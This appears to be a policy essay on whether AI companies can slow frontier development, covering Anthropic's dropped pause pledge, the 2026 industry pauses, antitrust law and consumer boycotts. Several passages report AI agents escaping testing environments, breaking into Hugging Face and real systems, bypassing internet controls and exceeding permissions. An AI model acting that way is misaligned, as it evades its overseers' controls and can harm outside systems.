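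A company may also gain from a reputation for care. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this the "race to the top". Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that applicants praise whatever Anthropic is known for, which could mislead rivals about what attracts recruits.

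Suppose a new model would raise a company's revenue by 10%. Releasing it six weeks late costs the company 60% of a week's revenue. If the delay also earns enough trust to raise revenue by 1%, the company makes up the loss in 60 weeks. But if 1% of its customers leave for a rival during the delay and never return, the two effects cancel out and the company never recovers the money.

According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that companies already have a strong incentive to fix their models' behaviour because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. That is plausible for a model that deletes its user's files, but much less so for one that helps its user attack somebody else, because the victim isn't the customer.

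Investors don't always punish a delay. On 30 November 2026, shortly after its stock market debut, Anthropic said it had pushed back its next model by at least six weeks, and its shares rose about 7% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). This is weak evidence that investors reward caution. Unconfirmed rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking had circulated all weekend, and investors may have taken the delay as a sign that the model was unusually powerful.

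### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling catastrophic risks that required stricter safeguards for more capable models. If Anthropic couldn't put the safeguards in place in time, it had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

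In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now publishes nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress toward them. It also reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that rivals' models create anyway, its board must approve the report, and so must its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company.

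Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close behind. Anthropic will then wait until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

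It's possible that neither situation will ever arise. While several companies are close together, none has a clear lead. If Anthropic has four such competitors, and each independently has an 80% chance of making a strong case for safety, the chance that all four do is only about 41%. Anthropic would also need strong evidence that all four had done so.

Anthropic's main reason for the change was what it called a "collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

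Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but tests rarely showed clearly whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. The US government had also turned against regulation, and some of the strictest safeguards seemed impossible without government help. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

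These are serious reasons, and admitting the change was better than quietly ignoring the pledge. But Anthropic also said that the situation it feared, in which it paused and reckless rivals went ahead, had not yet happened. It gave up the pledge because it expected competition to make it too hard to keep.

People disagree about how firm the promise was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. A commenter on the LessWrong version quotes an earlier explanation of such policies, which said companies would delay "if needed", and thinks it would be odd for that to have meant "unless other groups are not also delaying".

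Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people relied on the promise, and that breaking it made later cooperation between companies and governments harder. The harm to cooperation matters more in a race, because in an assurance game a company's promise is useful only if rivals believe it, and they now have a reason to doubt Anthropic's. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but every company is free to do that, so the clarification gives rivals no extra assurance.

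### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI had already made its own rules depend on its rivals. Since 2025, its Preparedness Framework, the equivalent of Anthropic's policy, has allowed it to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Rodriguez treats the clause as permission to cut corners whenever someone else does. These conditions make it somewhat stricter than that, although OpenAI itself judges whether they are met.

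Under the two policies, Anthropic will match its competitors if all of them are careful, and OpenAI may take fewer precautions if one of its competitors is careless. If every company followed rules like these, they could all stay careful for years, or all become careless after one bad release without any of them breaking its own policy.

### The pauses of 2026

Both companies nevertheless held back in 2026, somewhat to their own disadvantage. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It used the time to tighten security and run more tests on Astra.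 According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

A second pause followed in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an agent in a training run had got around OpenAI's internet controls and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training of its most capable models until it was confident in new safeguards. A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

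At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments (the simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks. Johnson (2026) notes in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies had escaped their testing environments that summer, and some had hacked into real systems.

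| Restraint | How long | What came before it | Did rivals match it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning and its largest run, August | Two weeks for the first, until 28 August for the second | The Hugging Face break-in | Partly. Anthropic paused some training at around the same time |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments, summer | Several weeks | Incidents across the industry, including its own | Partly. OpenAI paused some training at around the same time |
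| OpenAI pauses other training of its most capable models, September | Until it was confident in new safeguards | An agent evading internet controls | Apparently not |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | No known end date | Poor results in internal tests | Apparently not |
| Anthropic delays its next model, November | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei | No rival joined the announcement |

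On 30 September, during OpenAI's second pause, Google unveiled a frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, but restricted access to it at first.

These cases show that a company will sometimes stop without waiting for its rivals. But all except the last followed an incident or a failed test, when the company already had selfish reasons to stop. A company that keeps going just after losing control of a model may face lawsuits, lose customers or let the model do more damage. Repairing a known fault doesn't show that a company would slow down for a danger that hasn't appeared yet.

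### Amodei's plan and what came of it

Four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for the industry to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was that the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a swarm of AI agents could attack targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

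His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with help from their governments where the law requires it.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

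Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. The other two steps depended on other companies and on governments. Amodei said he wanted companies to take enough time over safety but did not want them to stop training models.

Several rival executives responded the same day. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to admit evaluators too, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he named no policy and that his company xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its work. Only Altman's promise on evaluators was specific enough to check. His earlier offer to slow down alongside rivals depended on what they did.

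Anthropic had carried out part of the plan by the end of November. Johnson reports that it had brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Their access may be narrower than promised. Mowshowitz says the companies have trade secrets to protect and aren't giving outsiders everything an employee would see.

The six-week delay was a further step, which Nolan says applied to training the next model and Johnson says applied to releasing it. Anthropic seems to have delayed both training and releases, because Amodei also wrote that it had paused the general release of new models until it improved the software that detects misuse. He added that it had limited its own staff's use of one model. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also describes a pause in general releases. The company had also moved dozens of technical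 staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It might extend the delay in January if it wasn't satisfied with its progress.

Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, while Anthropic will try waiting 14 days. A company that can't be sure its rivals will wait might well choose a short wait for itself and a long one for everybody, so the gap is a rough sign of how much competition limits what it will do alone.

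Amodei's proposed law would also require risk assessments and independent audits. He would rather block the training and release of models that lack adequate safeguards than cap the computing power used for AI research, because under the first approach a company could go faster by making its models safer. He wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. This is a welcome change from the draft bill that Wiblin criticised, which would have stripped states of many of their powers over AI companies.

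### When agreeing to slow down may be illegal

The second step of Amodei's plan may conflict with the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to reduce output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI as an agreement of this kind, and that existing exemptions, such as the one for joint research, give only partial protection. Amodei therefore asked the US government to mediate between companies or issue a waiver.

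Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, describes a lawsuit filed within a week by four people who pay for the companies' chatbots and want to represent other subscribers. They say the companies agreed to slow down, largely on the day of Amodei's essay, and that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

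The suit relies on executives' public statements. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that it cites Amodei's remark about needing a waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. OpenAI's Chris Lehane has said that companies don't need a waiver to work together on safety, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already been discussing an industry body to set standards.

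Lawyers disagree about how serious the antitrust problem is. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the companies had weakened their own legal position by what they said, because antitrust economists first ask whether an agreement reduces output. The companies could have stressed shared safety procedures and presented slower releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former antitrust policy director at the US Justice Department, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run.

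Critics who already suspected large companies of wanting to keep out newcomers are harsher. David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, called the request for a waiver a pretext for a cartel, and Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The suspicion has a precedent in European carmakers, which worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required and were fined about a billion dollars. An agreement on minimum safety standards could similarly become an agreement not to exceed them.

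A company may lawfully slow down alone. Assurances that its rivals will slow down too would reduce what it stands to lose, but they may also be evidence of an illegal deal. Geoffrey Irving's proposal that a company pause first and see whether others follow carries less legal risk than a negotiated promise to pause together. A government waiver could make an agreement safer, provided officials also checked that the agreement helped people outside the companies.

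The White House accord doesn't settle the matter or give companies the assurance that Amodei wanted. It sets no limit on the pace of AI development. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the accord calls for a board committee at each company, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

### Should a frontier company shut down?

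Some people think a frontier company should go well beyond pausing and close, announcing that it fears its product could end the human race and that nobody knows how to make it safe. They argue that politicians could hardly ignore a company that gave up hundreds of billions of dollars because of its own warning, and that rivals who say they would slow down if others did would see that one of them had. In a less drastic version, the company would stop building stronger models and spend all its remaining money on safety research and international agreements.

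The usual reply resembles Scott Alexander's objection to mass departures, that the race would go on without the people who worry most. The company could also no longer study the newest models, and outsiders might think a loss-making business was making a flattering excuse for its failure. Supporters can answer that this would be hard to believe of a company that investors value so highly, and that safety researchers could still study existing models or negotiate access to newer ones.

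Some invented figures show what the proposal has to achieve. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 22.5% if the careful company stays and 30% if it closes and nothing else changes. Suppose also that a strong law would reduce the chance to 5%, but will not pass if the company stays. Closing then lowers the risk only if it makes the law more than 30% likely. If the company's presence makes its rivals hurry so much that the risk is 30% whether it stays or closes, closing lowers the risk if it creates any chance of the law.

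A company that shut down and regretted it couldn't easily start again. A long pause would send a weaker signal but leave the company able to resume, so it seems a better first step. Still, the proposal raises a fair question about when a company would stop. Amodei rejects a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He says that AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei hasn't explained how Anthropic would find out. Without a published test, neither employees nor rivals can tell how close the company is to stopping.

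### Which game are the companies playing?

The executives' statements can't show whether the companies face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. In both games a company gains if its rival slows down, so it has reason to call for restraint. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is what a player in an assurance game would offer, but nobody has tested the promise yet.

The length of a delay probably matters too. Suppose two companies each choose how many months of extra testing to do. The first month cuts the chance of a disaster that would destroy the company by 5 percentage points, the second by 2.5, the third by 1.25, and so on. A month's delay costs a company 2% of its value if its rival has already released, but only 0.5% if its rival is still waiting. A company that expects its rival to wait two months will also stop after two, because a third month would cost it 2% of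 its value and reduce the risk by only 1.25 points. If it expects its rival to wait four months, it will also wait four, because the third and fourth months now cost only 0.5% each, less than it gains from the lower risk.

Both outcomes are stable, as in an assurance game, and the companies would prefer the longer delay. But if a disaster would also do nine times as much damage to outsiders as to the company, counting that damage would justify seven months of testing, as long as the rival also waits. Trust could move the companies from two months to four, but reaching seven would require a law or much more concern for outsiders.

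What happened in 2026 fits this fairly well. Companies paused for weeks on their own, asked for longer delays that would apply to everyone, and promised little that would mean giving up a lasting lead. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore look more like players in an assurance game who don't trust each other much, at least for delays of a few months. Over a year or more, the advantage of racing ahead may be so large that they face a prisoner's dilemma.

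They also have other rivals. Zuckerberg did not endorse the call to slow down, and xAI has said little about what it would do. If even one capable company would race no matter what the others did, the more cautious ones may race too, even though they would have waited for each other. Amodei could clarify his position by saying whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it, a question Mowshowitz takes from Scott Alexander. If he would, better assurances about the other parties could bring Anthropic into a pause; otherwise, Anthropic would join only if a law required it.

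## Do appeals to users and consumers help or hinder common rules?

Most people only use AI, so unlike chief executives and researchers, they have no work on a model to stop. They can cancel a subscription, switch to another company's chatbot or protest outside a legislature. Some campaigners want them to do all three. Others think that asking people to change their own habits serves the industry, because people who focus on their own conduct may forget to demand a law.

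### BP and the carbon footprint

Chater and Loewenstein (2023), two behavioural scientists who had spent years designing ways to change people's habits, make the fullest version of this charge in *The i-frame and the s-frame*. The paper distinguishes between two ways of looking at a social problem. In the individual frame, or i-frame, the problem comes from people's choices, and the remedy is to help them choose better. In the system frame, or s-frame, it comes from rules and institutions, and the remedy is to change those. For obesity, an i-frame remedy might be calorie labels, and an s-frame remedy might be a sugar tax.

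Chater and Loewenstein's main example is the oil company BP. In the early 2000s it advertised itself as "Beyond Petroleum" and offered a personal carbon footprint calculator, which nearly 300,000 people completed in 2004. Campaigners, newspapers and government agencies then made similar calculators. Chater and Loewenstein accept the argument that oil companies began to emphasize personal responsibility when they could no longer plausibly deny climate science. They describe a similar pattern in the food industry, which tells the public that diet is a matter of willpower while lobbying hard over food law. The lobbying suggests that these companies expect laws to affect them more than changes in people's habits would.

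Measures aimed at individuals also tend to achieve little. Across 126 trials by two American government teams, covering 23 million people, the average effect was 1.4%, compared with 8.7% in trials published in academic journals. Even a widely adopted measure can have a limited effect. When Swiss electricity companies put customers on a greener tariff unless they objected, more than 85% of households stayed on it for years. But the companies had a limited supply of green electricity, so at first the switch mostly changed who paid for it.

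Chater and Loewenstein don't want to abandon such measures, and they point out that the campaign against smoking used both gruesome warnings and taxes. They also don't blame the greed of individual executives, who they say are responding to the incentives of their own system.

AI users now get this kind of advice too. Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre (2026) end *The environmental impact of ICT* with good practices for people who want to reduce AI's environmental impact, which they say have a looser scientific basis than the rest of the report. They are university researchers who question technology companies' environmental claims, so this is hardly a case of industry shifting the blame. To accuse AI companies of that, critics would need evidence that the companies promote such advice to avoid regulation. Still, well-meant advice could weaken support for a law, and psychologists have tested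 whether it does.

### Does a small remedy weaken support for a large one?

Chater and Loewenstein rely partly on six experiments that Loewenstein ran with David Hagmann and Emily Ho, with about 4,400 participants. Most compared a carbon tax with a nudge, a policy that steers people without forcing them. The nudge would put households on renewable electricity unless they opted out. In the first experiment, 201 people made a hypothetical decision about a tax of $40 per ton of carbon. When the tax was the only option, 70% chose it. When people could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither, only 55% chose the tax, alone or with the nudge.

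A later experiment, with 802 people, emphasized what the tax would cost them. Offering the green nudge reduced support for the tax from 45% to 26%, but offering a nudge about retirement savings made no difference, so people weren't just reluctant to approve two policies at once. The effect also appeared among 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom said they had influenced policy in their work. Support for the tax was 76% among those who considered it first and 59% among those who considered the nudge first. In an experiment with 800 people, however, support fell by about eight percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

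In the last experiment, with 757 people, two messages removed the effect. Support for the tax was 70% when the question about it came first and 60% when the question about the nudge came first. But it was 72% among people who also learned how little the nudge would reduce total emissions, and 73% among those who learned that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes. Neither message made the nudge less popular. People seem to have hoped that the nudge would spare them the tax, and learning how little it would do was enough to correct this.

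People who have changed their own habits may react differently, since they are not choosing between two policies. Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating spillover*, asked 3,182 American adults about a state carbon tax. Beforehand, some ticked off which of 13 energy-saving actions they took, some also wrote about how those actions related to their values, and the rest did neither. Ticking the list reduced support slightly, by 0.16 standard deviations, when the description said that the tax would cost the average consumer about $60 a month. It had no detectable effect when the description said that industry would pay.

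In a second study, with 1,599 people, the tax was supported by 49.8% of those who had not thought about their habits and 45% of those who had ticked the list, a difference that could again be due to chance. But support was 57% among people who had also written about how their habits reflected their values, identity and view of how people should live. The Institute for Public Relations' *Does personal climate change mitigation behavior influence collective behavior* summarises other surveys that may explain why thinking about habits can either raise or lower support. In those surveys, reminding people of what they had done strengthened both their feeling that they had done enough and their sense of themselves as environmentalists.

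These effects are small compared with another result from the first study by Sparkman and colleagues. Describing the tax as a cost to industry instead of households raised support by 0.98 standard deviations, about six times as much as ticking the list had lowered it. Campaigners for a law therefore have more reason to worry about who appears to pay for it than about whether supporters have already changed their habits.

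The two sets of experiments don't really contradict each other. Hagmann and his colleagues offered people a cheap policy, the green nudge, as a possible substitute for an expensive one, while Sparkman and colleagues asked people about things they already did. A request to cancel a chatbot subscription is more like the personal actions in Sparkman's experiments, and the White House accord, which costs the public nothing, is more like the green nudge. If the climate results carry over, the accord is more likely than a boycott to weaken support for a binding law, and its critics could reduce that risk by explaining how little it requires.

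### Whether campaigners should practise what they preach

Personal conduct can also affect how persuasive an advocate is. In *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019) had 3,646 people read about a climate scientist who recommended a policy in a talk. In one version he had a modest, efficient home, and in the other a large one with a high energy bill. On a scale from −1 to +1, his average credibility was 0.51 with the modest home and 0.07 with the large one. Support for most of the policies tested was also lower with the large home, but only by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. For renewable energy, which nearly everyone already liked, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

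A second study, of 1,772 people, found that a scientist who had cut back on flying or on energy use at home was about as credible as one who had never used much. This is encouraging for people who change their minds late, as many critics of AI have. Jacob Coxon's promise to donate the value of his OpenAI shares may have similarly helped his credibility.

All these studies were about climate change and measured survey answers rather than votes, so applying them to AI involves some guesswork. Heating a large house emits carbon directly, whereas asking a chatbot a question doesn't make the next model more dangerous, though a subscription helps fund that model. A campaigner who wants to stop the training of more powerful models can also use an existing one without obvious hypocrisy. To test the effect directly for AI, researchers could ask a random half of the participants to list the ways they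 avoid AI products, then ask everyone about a law limiting the most powerful models.

### A designer sets his own limits

People who build products on top of models are between the companies that train the models and the people who chat with them. Andy Matuschak, who designs software for reading and learning, had ideas for a reading tool that used a language model. GPT-4 had just shocked him, and he thought the field was moving recklessly fast. In *Ethics of AI-based invention*, Matuschak (2023) recalls that one person in San Francisco told him not to worry, because "you're just not that important".

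Matuschak thought this was basically right about his direct effect. But young designers admire his work, start-ups copy it, and investors fund the copies without adopting his scruples. He also thought that if everyone considered it fine to build any useful AI product in a seemingly harmless field, many people would probably lose their jobs faster than they could find new ones. Yet he couldn't accept a rule against inventing anything that replaces workers, because it would have ruled out the steam engine.

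He settled on three commitments rather than a formula: he would release an AI product only if he expected it to do significant good, he would avoid hyping other people's AI products, and he would stay away from products that could directly replace many workers, become weapons or cause disastrous accidents. He thought his reading tool was acceptable for now.

His restraint did not make him less interested in laws. Although he knew self-driving cars might prevent many deaths, he wouldn't work on them until stronger safety nets or something else eased his fear of mass unemployment. He suggested taxing the cars to pay for pensions and programmes for the drivers they displaced. One essay can't show how most people behave, but it fits the finding that habits connected to a person's values can increase support for common rules. His worry about copycats applies much less to ordinary users, because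 few designers or investors watch them.

### The boycott of ChatGPT

The largest consumer protest against an AI company in 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT, urged people to leave ChatGPT over a military contract. According to International Business Times UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026), OpenAI agreed to supply AI for classified military networks hours after the government had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing the same deal on ethical grounds.

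American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on 28 February 2026 from the day before, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), published for Sensor Tower, which estimates app use. That day, Anthropic's Claude became the most popular free iPhone app in the United States, and its American downloads overtook ChatGPT's for the first time, according to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT*. Similarweb estimated that Claude's downloads that week were about 20 times their January level, but warned that politics might not be the only cause (Invezz, *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash*, 2026).

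A 295% rise shows how fast uninstalls grew, but not how many people left. If 100,000 people had uninstalled the app on the Friday, 395,000 would have done so on the Saturday, or about 0.04% of a billion users. New downloads of ChatGPT changed less. ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash* (2026) reports that they fell by 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday, after rising 14% the day before the news, which left them only about 6% below where they had started. QuitGPT said that more than 1.5 million people had taken action, but it counted people who shared a message or registered on its website as well as those who cancelled.

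The protest may have lasted for some time. Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026) reports that uninstalls were 413% higher in March than a year earlier and 132% higher in April, though an app with more users will also have more people leaving. It also reports that OpenAI had missed targets for users and revenue. But the user target was for the end of 2025, before the boycott began, and competition could explain the revenue shortfall just as well.

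The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* estimates what a much larger boycott would cost OpenAI. If ten million users left and 5% of them had been paying, the company would lose 500,000 subscribers and about $10 million a month. The article puts this at 0.33% of OpenAI's $30 billion revenue target for the year, though $120 million a year is 0.4%. If all ten million had been paying $20 a month, the loss would be $2.4 billion a year, or 8% of the target.

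A user who gives up AI altogether takes a little money out of the industry. Suppose a company's pace of development rises and falls exactly with its revenue. This is a generous assumption, since investors can make up a shortfall. A subscriber who pays $20 a month provides one 125-millionth of $30 billion in annual revenue, so her absence for a year delays the company by about a quarter of a second. The boycott of ten million would delay it by about a day and a half. Leaving could still be worthwhile if the danger is great enough and the subscription isn't worth much to her. Someone who used the free version may even save the company money by leaving, because it no longer has to pay for the computing power she used. A commenter on *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* raised this problem, but noted that departures might also shake investors' confidence.

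Switching to Claude has a different effect, because the money moves from one frontier company to another. It can reward a company for refusing a contract and make its rivals more reluctant to accept the next one. Switching therefore suits demands that one company can meet alone, as Google did when it gave up Project Maven. It is a poor way to slow the whole field, since the company that gains customers can spend their money on training its next model. A customer could try to reward whichever company delays its releases, but she would have to use an older model while its rivals' customers got newer ones.

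### From the march to the walkout

Political protesters can ask for a rule that also binds companies whose products they don't use, which customers can't get through their purchases. On 11 July 2026, about 400 people marched past the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) reports that the organisers wanted the head of every major AI company to promise to pause if all the others credibly did the same. Because the promise was conditional, a company could make it without falling behind. But the marchers had no way to compel a company that refused.

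The walkout on 20 October was much larger and aimed more at governments. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners including a nurses' union, the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement and Public Citizen. On Iris Marion Young's account, ordinary users can best meet their responsibility through groups like these. According to WTXL, the organisers wanted a pause on new AI development until the public had more say in how AI is used, a share of the economic benefits and stronger safety protections. Protests took place in more than 50 American cities, according to UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development*, which doesn't give a turnout figure.

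The protesters had varied grievances. Students at Florida A&M University were mainly worried about surveillance and software that rejects job applicants. Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026) reports that in Boston, the president of the state teachers' association called for "educators, not ed-tech". In Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*, Colorado organisers ask for a statewide moratorium and limits on data centres, and one student complains about classmates who use AI to cheat. The range of grievances probably brought more people out, but it also makes the demand easier to deflect. A politician could pass a law on surveillance or hiring and tell the protesters she had listened, without slowing the development of any frontier model.

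Irreplaceable compares the October walkout with June 1982, when a million people filled Central Park in New York to demand a nuclear freeze, and claims that Washington and Moscow then backed away from nuclear war. The superpowers did later reduce their arsenals, but the order of events doesn't show how much the march contributed. The walkout is too recent to have a similar record, and its effect will be hard to isolate because it followed months of public warnings from AI researchers.

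Even so, it had a more plausible route to changing development than the boycott did. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development, which gave sympathetic legislators something specific to support. Attari and colleagues cite research finding that legislators respond far more to organised activists than to general public opinion. Limits on data centres could also slow companies by restricting their computing power, although if only one state imposes limits, companies may just build in another.

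Protesters can both cancel a subscription and demand a law. Cancelling may make an advocate more credible, and it does little harm to the campaign unless she or her audience mistakes it for a solution. The carbon tax experiments suggest that an organiser who asks people to cancel should tell them how little it will do by itself and name the law she wants in the same message.
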